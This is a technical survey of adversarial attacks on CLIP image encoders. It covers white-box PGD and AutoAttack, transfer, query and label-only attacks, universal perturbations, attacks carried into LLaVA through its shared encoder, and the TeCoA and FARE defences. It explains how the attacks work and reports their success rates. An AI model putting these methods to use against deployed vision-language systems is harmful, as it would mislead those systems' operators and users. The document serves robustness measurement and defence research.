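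Other studies of the same kind of network found no such robustness. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) reports that a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had 97% accuracy on clean images and 0% after PGD with an L2 limit. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that transformers had less than 6% accuracy under PGD and MIM on each of three datasets, including CIFAR-10.

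The faulty entries also affect the comparison with CLIP. The standard ViT-B/16 averages 68% accuracy over the four white-box attacks at 8/255, while CLIP ViT-B/16 averages 8%. But DeepFool's median distances for the two models are close, at 0.0026 and 0.0020. Wang and colleagues conclude from average accuracies across attacks that CLIP is more vulnerable than the standard models on CIFAR-10, and this row exaggerates the contrast.

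CLIP's rows do not have this problem. Its gradients lead to adversarial examples, and the distances they give agree with DeepFool's. CLIP ViT-B/32 does show a large difference between single-step and iterative attacks, with 26.79% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under BIM, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes as a further warning sign. But the ordinary ResNet-56 shows the same pattern, and the iterative attack succeeds on every image for both models.

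## Benchmarks at fixed budgets from 1/255 to 4/255

Most papers on CLIP's robustness fix a budget, usually 1/255, 2/255 or 4/255, and attack every test image within it, rather than searching for the smallest change that flips each label. They report robust accuracy, the percentage of images that CLIP still labels correctly after the attack. Images that CLIP mislabels before the attack also count as failures.

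A perfect attack would succeed on exactly those images whose minimum distance lies within the budget. Real attacks miss some of them, so a reported robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and a high figure can mean either a robust model or a weak attack. Robust accuracy can also fall below chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, because an attacker who knows the correct label can steer the model away from it every time.

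### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It differs from the BIM attack in RoZ only in its starting point, which is often the original image plus random noise within the budget. After each step along the sign of the gradient, a projection brings the perturbation back within the budget and every colour value back between 0 and 1. For an L-infinity budget, it moves each colour value that is out of range to the nearest value that is within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. For an L2 budget, it multiplies the whole perturbation δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε.

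In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) use a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, a quarter of the budget. On the 8-bit scale, a colour value of 100 can range from 96 to 104 and moves by 1 at each step. If it is at 103.5 and the gradient is positive, the step raises it to 104.5 and the projection lowers it to 104. A value of 254 can range only from 250 to 255 because 255 is the maximum.

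"PGD-10" means PGD with ten steps. With this step size, ten steps cover 2.5ε, and the allowed range is 2ε wide, which leaves only 0.5ε for changes of direction. Kim and Um run 100 steps against CLIP's transformers.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to begin with long steps, which explore the allowed region but overshoot. It shortens them only when progress stalls, because short steps refine the image but may never move it far from the starting point.

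The first step size is 2ε, enough to carry any value across its whole range. Each move adds 75% of the new gradient step to 25% of the previous move. In a run of 100 steps, the program checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and it halves the step size in either of two cases:

- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

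After halving the step size, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. Seven halvings would reduce the step size to ε/64. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. Auto-PGD was stronger than the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy loss and on 35 with their own loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). On average, robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was only 0.84 percentage points lower with cross-entropy, and 1.94 lower with DLR, than under the PGD setting that was most often the strongest.

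### AutoAttack and its nine targets

Even when any wrong label will do, aiming at particular ones can help, because an untargeted loss may push the image in a poor direction. In the DeepFool example, the frog photograph was closer to "truck" (0.011) than to the runner-up, "cat" (0.014). With a budget of 3/255, or about 0.012, an attack aimed at "truck" succeeds, but one aimed at "cat" fails. Cross-entropy has another possible weakness, which is that its gradient mixes the directions towards several rival labels, and these may partly cancel.

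Running one attack per target avoids the need to choose a single target. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails, so adding a target can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it.

Aiming the DLR loss at a target t requires a change to its denominator. Write z_y for the true label's logit, z_t for the target's, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ for the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The targeted loss is

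−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

Suppose the logits are 26 for "frog", 22 for "cat", 18 for "truck" and 17 for "ship", and the target is "truck". The untargeted version divides by z₁ − z₃, which here is the gap between "frog" and "truck". The numerator is the same gap, so the loss would stay at −1 however the pixels changed, and its gradient would be zero. Replacing z₃ with the average of the third and fourth logits makes the loss −8/8.5, or about −0.94, and it then changes with the pixels. CLIP's logit scale cancels out, as in the untargeted version. The formula needs at least four labels, so it doesn't work on two-label datasets.

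Croce and Hein combined their attacks with two older ones in AutoAttack, which has become the standard stress test for defences. Its parts are:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, from one starting point
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, once for each of nine targets
- FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, also with nine targets
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and may query the model 5,000 times

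The first three attacks run for 100 iterations each time. An image that is still classified correctly after every attack has therefore been through 1,900 gradient iterations, compared with ten in PGD-10. Nine targets cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models with defences. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than 10% lower than the original papers reported.

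### Undefended CLIP on 16 datasets

In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP on ImageNet and 15 other datasets, before and after retraining it to resist attacks. Later papers kept most of these datasets and usually start with a budget of 1/255.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, tested the undefended ViT-B/32 model on 16 datasets with ten-step attacks. Besides PGD with cross-entropy, they used an attack named CW after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, whose usual loss is the highest wrong logit minus the true one. These are some of the accuracies:

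| Dataset | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | CW, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.12% | 0.74% | 0.87% | 0.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.14% | 0.26% | 0.29% | 0.05% |
| STL-10 (objects) | 96.40% | 11.0% | 12.23% | 0.16% |
| ImageNet | 59.69% | 1.15% | 1.46% | 0.00% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 85.66% | 14.67% | 20.88% | 0.59% |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 81.72% | 8.47% | 9.69% | 0.12% |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 87.44% | 1.04% | 1.64% | 0.00% |
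| DTD (textures) | 40.64% | 2.98% | 2.87% | 0.11% |
| FGVC Aircraft (models) | 20.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PCAM (tissue samples) | 52.02% | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Average of all 16 | 61.51% | 2.70% | 3.54% | 0.09% |

The smallest change that an 8-bit file can record is thus enough to make CLIP misclassify nearly every image. The average accuracy of 2.70% overstates how well CLIP does on most of the datasets, because Caltech101, STL-10 and Caltech256 account for almost four fifths of the total. The other 13 datasets average 0.7%.

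The CIFAR-10 figure is consistent with the RoZ result for the same encoder. The median minimum distance in the RoZ test was 0.002, and fewer than 1% of images are still classified correctly here at a budget of 0.0039. If both tests altered images at the same resolution, nearly half of the images must have minimum distances between those two values.

Raising the budget from 1/255 to 4/255 reduced accuracy on STL-10 from 11.0% to 0.16%, but on CIFAR-10 only from 0.74% to 0.43%. Images that withstand 1/255 because they lie slightly farther from the decision boundary should mostly be misclassified at 4/255, as they were on STL-10. The 43 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images still classified correctly at 4/255 are more likely cases where the ten-step attack failed to find an adversarial example that exists. *Diversifying Counterattacks* reported 0.00% accuracy with the same number of steps and the same budget.

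Schlarmann and colleagues tested a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, with a stronger attack consisting of two Auto-PGD runs of 100 iterations each, one with cross-entropy loss and one with the targeted DLR loss. At 2/255, accuracy fell to 0.0% on 13 of the 14 datasets, including CIFAR-10, where it had been 95.2%. On the other dataset, a set of sketches of ImageNet objects, accuracy was 0.1% at 2/255 and 0.0% at 4/255.

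### Why some datasets hold out at 1/255

CLIP still classifies an attacked image correctly if the correct label's lead over every other label is large compared with how quickly the attack can reduce that lead. *TIMA* (2024) defines the logit margin as the image's cosine similarity to the correct label minus its cosine similarity to the most confusing one.

RoZ allows a rough estimate of how large a cosine lead an image needs to survive an attack. If a lead of 0.04 disappears at ε = 0.002 and the response is linear, a budget of 1/255 can close a lead of about 0.08, and a budget of 4/255 can close one of about 0.31, which is most of the normal range of CLIP's cosines. The response won't stay linear that far, but the estimate suggests why a few images survive 1/255 and practically none survive 4/255.

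When labels are similar, the correct one outscores the others by a smaller margin. CLIP has nearly the same clean accuracy on Oxford Pets and Caltech256, but under attack its accuracy falls to 1.04% on Oxford Pets and 8.47% on Caltech256. Oxford Pets covers 37 breeds of cat and dog, many of which look alike, while Caltech256 covers about 256 kinds of object with little in common. The number of labels therefore matters less than how similar the closest wrong label is to the correct one.

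CLIP was vulnerable on PCAM even though the dataset has only two labels, for tissue samples with and without a tumour. Its clean accuracy there is close to chance, so presumably the model scores the two labels almost equally and a small perturbation reverses its answer.

The labels cannot be the whole explanation, because CLIP's results differ between STL-10 and CIFAR-10, which share nine of their ten classes. STL-10's images are 96 by 96 pixels, while CIFAR-10's are 32 by 32. CLIP correctly classifies 96.40% of STL-10 images without an attack and 11.0% under attack at 1/255, compared with 85.12% and 0.74% for CIFAR-10. Higher-resolution images may give larger margins, or CLIP may respond less steeply to changes in them. Computing the margin and gradient for each image would show which.

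Clean accuracy does not reliably predict accuracy under attack across datasets. CLIP labels fewer than half of the DTD texture images correctly without an attack, but it still labels 2.98% correctly under attack, almost three times the figure for pets.

### 42% or less than 1%

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, also tested undefended ViT-B/32 with ten PGD steps at 1/255. Their figures look nothing like those of Xing and colleagues:

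| Dataset | Xing and colleagues, PGD-10 | Wang, Zhang and colleagues, PGD-10 | Wang, Zhang and colleagues, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.74% | 42.18% | 8.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.26% | 17.57% | 3.90% |
| STL-10 | 11.0% | 67.77% | 13.47% |
| ImageNet | 1.15% | 6.09% | 0.00% |
| Caltech256 | 8.47% | 23.76% | 0.15% |
| PCAM | 0.08% | 51.61% | 0.16% |
| Average of 16 | 2.70% | 17.38% | 1.74% |

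Neither paper explains the gap, but the last column accounts for part of it. Most of the images that CLIP still classified correctly under PGD in the second test had adversarial examples within the budget. On PCAM, PGD hardly lowered the clean accuracy of 53.40%, but AutoAttack reduced it to almost zero. That version of PGD was weak, so the 42.18% on CIFAR-10 is not evidence that CLIP resists attacks there.

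One possible cause of the difference is the PGD step, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues write with the gradient itself instead of its sign. If their program did the same, an image with a small gradient would barely move in ten steps. The formula may be shorthand, however, as papers often leave out such details. Both papers also omit the logit scale from their formulas, so this omission doesn't explain the difference.

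The two tests also used different data. Both averages cover 16 datasets, but one includes TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the other includes Country211, where the task is to identify where a photograph was taken. Clean accuracy on Caltech101 was 85.66% in one paper and 32.42% in the other, so the labels or images must have differed. Sample size may have differed too. Ten of the 16 PGD figures from Wang, Zhang and colleagues for undefended CLIP are multiples of 1/512, truncated to two decimals, as expected if those tests used 512 images. At 42% accuracy, a sample of that size has a standard error of about two percentage points, far too small to explain a gap of 41 points.

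On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, CLIP classified more images correctly under AutoAttack in one paper than under ten steps of PGD in the other, even though AutoAttack is a much stronger attack. The images in these datasets are small, so CLIP has to enlarge them. Xing and colleagues mention that preprocessing strongly affected results on exactly these three datasets, but they were describing retrained models. The AutoAttack figures could be higher because one attack changed the small originals and the other changed the enlarged images.

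### Steps, loss, prompts and precision

Extra steps help most when the attacker's goal is difficult. Ten good steps are nearly enough to flip a label on undefended CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues also attacked LLaVA, which uses CLIP's encoder, and tried to make it output a chosen sentence exactly. All 150 attempts succeeded with 10,000 iterations at 2/255, but the attack was much less successful with 500 iterations.

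The choice of attack loss made little difference in the tests by Xing and colleagues, where average robust accuracy was 2.70% with cross-entropy and 3.54% with CW. It could matter more on single datasets, such as Stanford Cars, where the figures were 0.02% and 2.38%. An image is robust only if it survives both attacks, so the lower figure is always the better estimate. The loss has more effect on models with defences. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that Mao and colleagues had used the untargeted DLR loss, which is weaker than the targeted one.

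Prompts change the clean accuracy that each benchmark starts from. Xing and colleagues wrote "a photo of" before each class name, while Schlarmann and colleagues averaged the embeddings of several templates. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that adding a single learned word to the prompts raised robustness at 4/255 by 8.5% on average over hand-written prompts. Such a gain seems unlikely with the original encoder, which keeps almost no accuracy at that budget, and in RoZ better prompts barely changed the distances. Prompts probably help only once the image encoder has some robustness.

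Low numerical precision can weaken an attack without anyone noticing. Programs often save time by storing numbers in 16 bits (half precision) instead of 32 (single precision). At CLIP's scale, the true label's probability rounds to exactly 1 in 16-bit arithmetic at a cosine lead of 0.083, about half the lead needed in 32-bit arithmetic. The part of the cross-entropy gradient that lowers the true label's score is then zero. For their attacks on models such as LLaVA, Schlarmann and colleagues first ran a low-compute attack in half precision. They then attacked the images that had withstood it in single precision, because single-precision attacks are stronger.

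Papers that report the same figure did not always measure it independently. Kim and Um copied their figure of 0.43% for undefended CLIP on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 from Xing and colleagues, along with those for four other datasets.

### Larger and newer models

Kim and Um did run their own tests on ten other datasets, which include pets, cars, food, textures and satellite images. They compared four of OpenAI's encoders at 4/255:

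| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 54.5% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 69.9% | 0.0% |

The largest encoder is 15 percentage points more accurate than the ResNet50 on unaltered images but no more accurate on attacked ones. Kim and Um attacked the ResNet50 with ten steps and the transformers with 100, so the ResNet50's 0.1% doesn't show that it is more robust. They also tested ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and four ImageNet variants, including sketches and artistic renditions, and its robust accuracy was 0.0% on all five.

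A budget of 4/255, like 8/255 in RoZ, is too large to rank these encoders. A fairer test of the effect of encoder size would run the same strong attack on each encoder at budgets below 1/255. Published tests are instead moving toward larger budgets. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) uses budgets from 1/255 to 32/255, a range that suits a comparison of defences but gives no information about differences among undefended models.

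The four encoders also share OpenAI's training data, so comparing them cannot show whether training on other data would help. Newer contrastive models such as Google's SigLIP 2 differ from CLIP in their data and loss function. An attacker can differentiate their scores with respect to the pixels in the same way, but researchers have to measure how large a perturbation is needed for each model. Higher accuracy on ordinary images cannot replace that measurement, since it gave ViT-L/14 little protection against attacks.

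*Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes a version of CLIP trained from the start to match captions with adversarially altered images. This training made it much more robust, and it could still classify images zero-shot, so matching images with text does not by itself make a model this fragile.

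## Attacks without the target model's gradients

The pixel attacks described so far used CLIP's own gradients, which an attacker can't compute if the model's owner keeps its weights secret. Researchers measure how much weaker attacks are without these gradients by attacking a released CLIP model as if its weights were secret.

The two main attacks that don't require the target model's gradients are transfer attacks and query attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and then tries it on the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends altered images to the target and uses the model's outputs to decide what to change next. The attacker can also look for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images, instead of computing a new one for each image.

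### Perturbations from an ordinary network

A transferred perturbation works better the more closely the substitute's gradient matches the target's. Suppose the attack moves every colour value by ε in the direction given by the substitute's gradient. Let a be the fraction of the target's total slope that comes from values moved in the right direction for the target, minus the fraction from values moved in the wrong direction. By the linear estimate used earlier, the perturbation has a times the effect of a white-box perturbation with the same ε, so the attacker needs a budget 1/a times as large to match it.

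For CLIP ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-10, the median white-box distance was 0.002. If the substitute is right for 60% of the slope and wrong for 40%, a is 0.2 and the attacker needs a distance of about 0.01, or 2.6/255. If the two gradients are unrelated, the perturbation is no better than random noise, and a is typically about 1/√n. The required distance is then about 0.11 on the original 3,072 values, or 0.78 on the enlarged image.

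In RoZ, Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on a substitute model, ResNet-152, and tried them on CLIP. They used FGSM, BIM, MIM and DIM, which randomly transforms the image during the attack so that the result depends less on the substitute's details. For ViT-B/32, the median distances from the original images were between 0.58 and 0.87, so the perturbations were hardly better than noise and would ruin the picture for people too.

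These are the accuracies that remained at 8/255. The ranges cover the four transfer attacks and the two query attacks:

| Model | CIFAR-10, transfer | CIFAR-10, query | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, transfer | ImageNet, query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | 36.0–44.7% | 1.1% | 76.1% | 47.9–56.2% | 57.9–59.6% |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 60.0–70.2% | 17.7–18.4% | 59.9% | 51.8–54.3% | 29.8–30.5% |
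| Standard ViT-B/32 | 94.1–94.6% | 87.3% | 78.7% | 76.3–77.0% | 71.9–72.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 83.9–88.3% | 61.1–61.3% | 63.4% | 61.0–62.8% | 40.5–41.0% |

BIM reduced both CLIP models to 0% accuracy at this budget when it used CLIP's own gradients. Without them, ViT-B/32 kept 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.0% under the single-step FGSM. BIM's extra steps probably fit the perturbation more closely to the ResNet-152.

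Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is more vulnerable than the standard models to transfer attacks, but their ResNet results show the opposite. On ImageNet, the transferred perturbations lowered the standard ResNet50's accuracy by 20 to 28 percentage points and CLIP ResNet50's by only 6 to 8. The standard ResNet50 is a smaller network of the same family as the substitute, a ResNet-152, while CLIP's version learned from captions instead of class labels. CLIP lost less accuracy mainly because it has little in common with the substitute, so the result is poor evidence that CLIP would resist attacks made with a better-chosen one.

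### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target reports a probability for each label, the attacker can directly measure the effect of a change to the image. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes two common approaches. One is random search, which tries a change and keeps it if the attacker's loss falls. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, works this way. The other is to estimate the gradient and then follow it as in a white-box attack. RoZ used two methods of the second kind, NES (natural evolution strategies) and SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation).

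The most obvious way to estimate a gradient is to move one colour value slightly up and then slightly down, and compare the scores. This takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for a single gradient of a CIFAR-10 image. As *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) explains, it is cheaper to change all the values at once along q random directions, which takes 2q queries regardless of the image's size. In the version of NES that *VLMInferSlow* (2025) uses, each direction is a pattern of Gaussian noise μⱼ, which the program both adds and subtracts:

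ĝ = (1 / 2qη) Σⱼ [L(x + ημⱼ) − L(x − ημⱼ)] μⱼ

Here L is the attacker's loss and η sets the strength of the noise. The bracketed term measures how much the loss changes along μⱼ, so the patterns that change the loss most get the most weight.

The estimate is noisy: with q directions and an image of d values, its cosine with the true gradient is roughly √(q/(q + d)). For 50 directions and 3,072 values, that is 0.13, so a sign step achieves only about 13% of what a white-box step would. Over many steps, the errors partly cancel while the components along the true gradient add up. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, combining 12 such estimates would give a cosine of about 0.40 and would take 1,200 queries.

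RoZ allowed only 12 iterations at the fixed budget of 8/255, which is very few for a method like this, and its own results show that it was too few. When searching for the minimum perturbation, RoZ allowed 20 iterations per trial, and the median distance for CLIP ViT-B/32 was 0.023, or 5.9/255. At least half of the images therefore have adversarial examples within 5.9/255, yet the 12-iteration run left 61% correctly classified at 8/255.

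Even these weak attacks lowered CLIP ViT-B/32's ImageNet accuracy by about 22 points, compared with about 7 for the standard ViT-B/32. This fits the white-box results, in which the distance to the decision boundary was several times smaller for CLIP. When the boundary is that close, a rough estimate of the gradient is often enough to cross it.

### When the target reports only a label

Some systems return the chosen label without scores. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, attacked ViT-H/14, a large CLIP-type model, using only its labels. Their method picks a direction in which every colour value moves up or down by the same amount, and measures how far the image must move before the label changes. It then reverses the direction for a group of values and keeps the reversal if the distance shrinks.

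The attack was tested on 200 images from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. It succeeded on 50% of the images within 100 queries, 78.5% within 1,000 and all of them within 40,000. HSJA, an older method, succeeded on only 40% within 40,000 queries.

### Models that share CLIP's encoder

Transfer works much better when the attacker's substitute model contains the same encoder as the target. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA have different language models but use the same unmodified CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14. Schlarmann and colleagues altered photographs to worsen OpenFlamingo's captions, with a budget of 4/255, and then gave the same altered images to LLaVA. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones.

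Images made for OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's score from 115.5 on the original photographs to 25.5, compared with 3.1 for an attack computed on LLaVA itself. Images made for LLaVA reduced OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3, compared with 1.1 for an attack on OpenFlamingo itself.

This is a transfer attack on LLaVA as a whole, but it is close to a white-box attack on the encoder. The perturbation can affect the language model only through the image embedding, and both language models receive the same damaged embedding. Keeping the language model secret therefore offers little protection if the encoder is public. The transfer fails when LLaVA uses an encoder retrained to resist attacks.

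A common origin is not enough if the weights have since changed. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, tested CLIP ResNet50 against DenseCLIP, an object detector that starts from the same encoder and trains it further. They used ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255, twice that of the LLaVA experiment:

| Attack computed on | CLIP: correct caption ranked first | DenseCLIP: detection score |
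|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.24% | 24.0 |
| CLIP | 0.1% | 20.3 |
| DenseCLIP | 42.08% | 0.0 |
| Both in turn (MT-AdvCLIP) | 0.24% | 5.1 |

Each attack ruined the performance of the model it was computed on but barely affected the other model. Further training seems to have changed the encoder's gradients enough to prevent most of the transfer, although the difference between the two models' tasks may also have contributed.

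Liu, Liang and colleagues' method, MT-AdvCLIP, allots 6/255 of the perturbation budget to attacking DenseCLIP and then 2/255 to attacking CLIP. It reduces DenseCLIP's detection score by 78.8%, though another table in the paper gives 89.8% for what appears to be the same setting. The result shows that a single perturbation can fool both models, but because the method uses both models' gradients, it does not show that an attacker with access to only one model could find such a perturbation.

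### One pattern for many images

To find a universal perturbation, the attacker adds the same pattern to a batch of images at each step and adjusts it to lower the average loss over the batch. The pattern can't be tailored to any one image, so it usually needs a larger budget than a single-image perturbation.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, made such patterns for CLIP with a budget of 12/255. The attack is untargeted and uses no labels. It lowers the cosine similarity between each image's embedding before and after the change. They tested the patterns on nine encoders that they had not used to make them, including five of OpenAI's. Their success rate is the fraction of a model's clean accuracy that the pattern removes:

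| Substitute encoders in the pool | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Average of 8 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% | 31.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 86.6% | 56.0% | 69.2% |
| 32 | 86.9% | 62.8% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 87.6% | 63.4% | 75.6% |

On CIFAR-10, an attack success rate of 87.6% would reduce a model's accuracy from 90% to about 11%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

With several substitutes, the pattern has to rely on weaknesses they share, which a new encoder is more likely to have too. X-Transfer saves computing time by using only some of the pool at each step, favouring encoders the pattern has not yet fooled. Choosing them at random worked nearly as well, with an average of 66.9% instead of 69.2% for the pool of 16, so most of the improvement over a single substitute comes from the variety of encoders.

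The type of encoder also matters. Huang and colleagues found that patterns made on CLIP's ResNets worked poorly against its transformers, though patterns made on transformers did carry over to ResNets. This may be another reason why RoZ's ResNet-152 was a poor substitute for ViT-B/32. But attacks made on an ordinary network can work better than RoZ's did. An older universal pattern made on a ResNet-152 removed 23.6% of CLIP's ImageNet accuracy on average in Huang and colleagues' comparison, whereas RoZ's transfer attacks removed less than 4% of ViT-B/32's. The universal pattern had a larger budget, and the method for making it may also have been better.

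Huang and colleagues also tested their patterns on LLaVA. The best one lowered LLaVA's caption score on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, by 29.6%. The images made for OpenFlamingo had lowered the score by 78% with a third of the budget, but those attacks had the advantages of using exactly the same encoder as LLaVA and being made separately for each image.

### One CLIP model against ordinary classifiers

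An attacker can also use CLIP as the substitute when the target is a different kind of model. UnivIntruder, introduced by Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, uses a single public CLIP model, an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, to make universal targeted perturbations against ordinary classifiers with fixed class lists. The attacker knows the class names but has no access to the target's weights or training images.

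UnivIntruder adds the pattern to unrelated public images and measures how each image's embedding changes. It compares the direction of that change with the direction from the text embedding of the image's own label to that of the target label, say "ship". The loss falls as the change aligns more with the direction towards the target label than with the directions towards the other class names. At each step, UnivIntruder also randomly rotates, shifts and rescales the altered images and covers parts of them.

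On CIFAR-10, the perturbation made the target models classify 96.5% of images as "ship" on average, and 99.4% for the most vulnerable model. On ImageNet, where the chosen label was "barrel", the average was 67% and the highest rate was 85.1%. These rates are for a budget of 32/255, which allows each colour value to change by up to an eighth of the full range. This budget is 32 times the 1/255 at which undefended CLIP loses nearly all its accuracy to a white-box attack, and about 63 times the median minimum distance for CLIP ViT-B/32 in RoZ.

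The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 92.9% at a perturbation budget of 24/255 and 71.1% at 16/255. Ten volunteers with experience in the field judged images at different budgets. At 32/255 they could usually see the perturbation, though they called only 32.7% of the images abnormal. At 16/255 they could not see the perturbation in 64.5% of the images.

The large budget makes transfer easier because the two models' gradients don't have to match nearly as closely, though it can't fully explain the attack's success. Random noise of this strength may cause many errors, but it wouldn't make a model classify nearly every image as a ship. Earlier transfer methods that Xu and colleagues ran with the same CLIP model succeeded on at most 28.2% of ImageNet images on average. The random transformations were essential to UnivIntruder. Without them, its success against ImageNet ResNets fell from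 77.6% to 2.4%, presumably because the pattern then relied on quirks of the one CLIP model.

The exact class names mattered much less. When Xu and colleagues gave the attack paraphrases such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", its success rate fell by no more than about five percentage points. Fort found something similar with synonyms, and Xu and colleagues report success rates for theirs. Because the target models here don't read text, the result shows only that the attacker can describe the labels loosely. It doesn't show that the same pattern would still work on CLIP with a new list of labels.

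Transfer and query attacks can also be combined. Xu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using the UnivIntruder pattern as the starting point for a query attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, with a budget of 16/255. This reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12.

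## TeCoA and FARE: retraining CLIP on attacked images

Undefended CLIP loses nearly all its accuracy at a budget of 1/255. Adversarial fine-tuning makes the attack harder by further training the image encoder on attacked images. It leaves the text encoder unchanged, so users can still type any labels. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* introduced this defence for CLIP under the name TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). It reports that robust accuracy rose by an average of more than 31 percentage points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

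### What the two methods train for

Each training step has two parts. The program first attacks a batch of images with PGD, using the encoder's current weights, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The attacks therefore keep adapting to the encoder as it changes. For TeCoA, the weights θ minimise the average over the training images of

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log p_y(x + δ)

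where p_y is the zero-shot probability of the correct label y. The maximum is the usual untargeted attack, and minimising it keeps the attacked image matched to the correct label's text.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this loss. It uses only the 1,000 ImageNet class names as labels, so training can distort the embedding in ways that affect only other labels. It also depends only on cosines, so the embedding's length can change without affecting the loss. This doesn't harm zero-shot classification, but it can affect LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which use the embedding without normalising it.

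Their alternative, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor the text encoder. It minimises the average of

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖₂²

Here f_θ is the encoder being trained and f₀ is a frozen copy of the original. The attack alters the image to move its embedding under f_θ as far as it can from f₀'s embedding of the clean image, and training updates f_θ to reduce that distance. Since δ = 0 is one of the allowed perturbations, the loss also keeps the embeddings of unaltered images close to their original values.

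On 500 ImageNet images, an attack at 4/255 moved the original encoder's embeddings by an average squared distance of 904. For encoders trained at 4/255, the attacked embeddings were 82 from the original encoder's embeddings of the unaltered images with FARE, and 335 with TeCoA. Most of TeCoA's distance came from the retraining, since its embeddings of unaltered images were already 293 away, compared with 48 for FARE.

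### From embedding distance to cosine

FARE trains on distances between embeddings, but CLIP classifies by cosines. Schlarmann and colleagues connect the two with a bound. For any text embedding w,

|cos(f_θ, w) − cos(f₀, w)| ≤ 2 ‖f_θ − f₀‖ / max(‖f_θ‖, ‖f₀‖)

The proof starts with w scaled to length 1. The difference between the cosines is then the dot product of w with the difference between the two normalised image embeddings, so it is at most the distance between those embeddings. If both embeddings were normalised by the same length, this distance would be ‖f_θ − f₀‖ divided by that length. Correcting for their different lengths adds at most the same amount again, which gives the factor of 2.

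If the FARE loss reached zero, the retrained encoder would therefore classify every attacked image as the original classifies the clean one. In practice, training stops far short of zero loss. The bound guarantees that a cosine lead of 0.04 survives only if each of the two cosines changes by less than 0.02, which requires the embedding to move by less than 1% of its length. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, measured the movement for a FARE version of ViT-B/32. With both embeddings scaled to length 1, the mean squared distance under attack was 0.194, or a distance of about 0.44, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything. FARE's robustness must come from something the bound leaves out, probably that most of the movement is in directions that barely affect the comparison between labels.

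### CIFAR-10 results for ViT-L/14

Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods on ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. They then tested the encoders on CIFAR-10, which neither method had trained on, using the two Auto-PGD attacks described earlier on 1,000 images at their original resolution:

| Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 95.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
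| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 87.5% | 63.7% | 31.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 89.5% | 60.3% | 25.9% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 79.6% | 59.7% | 37.1% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 77.7% | 57.3% | 34.6% |

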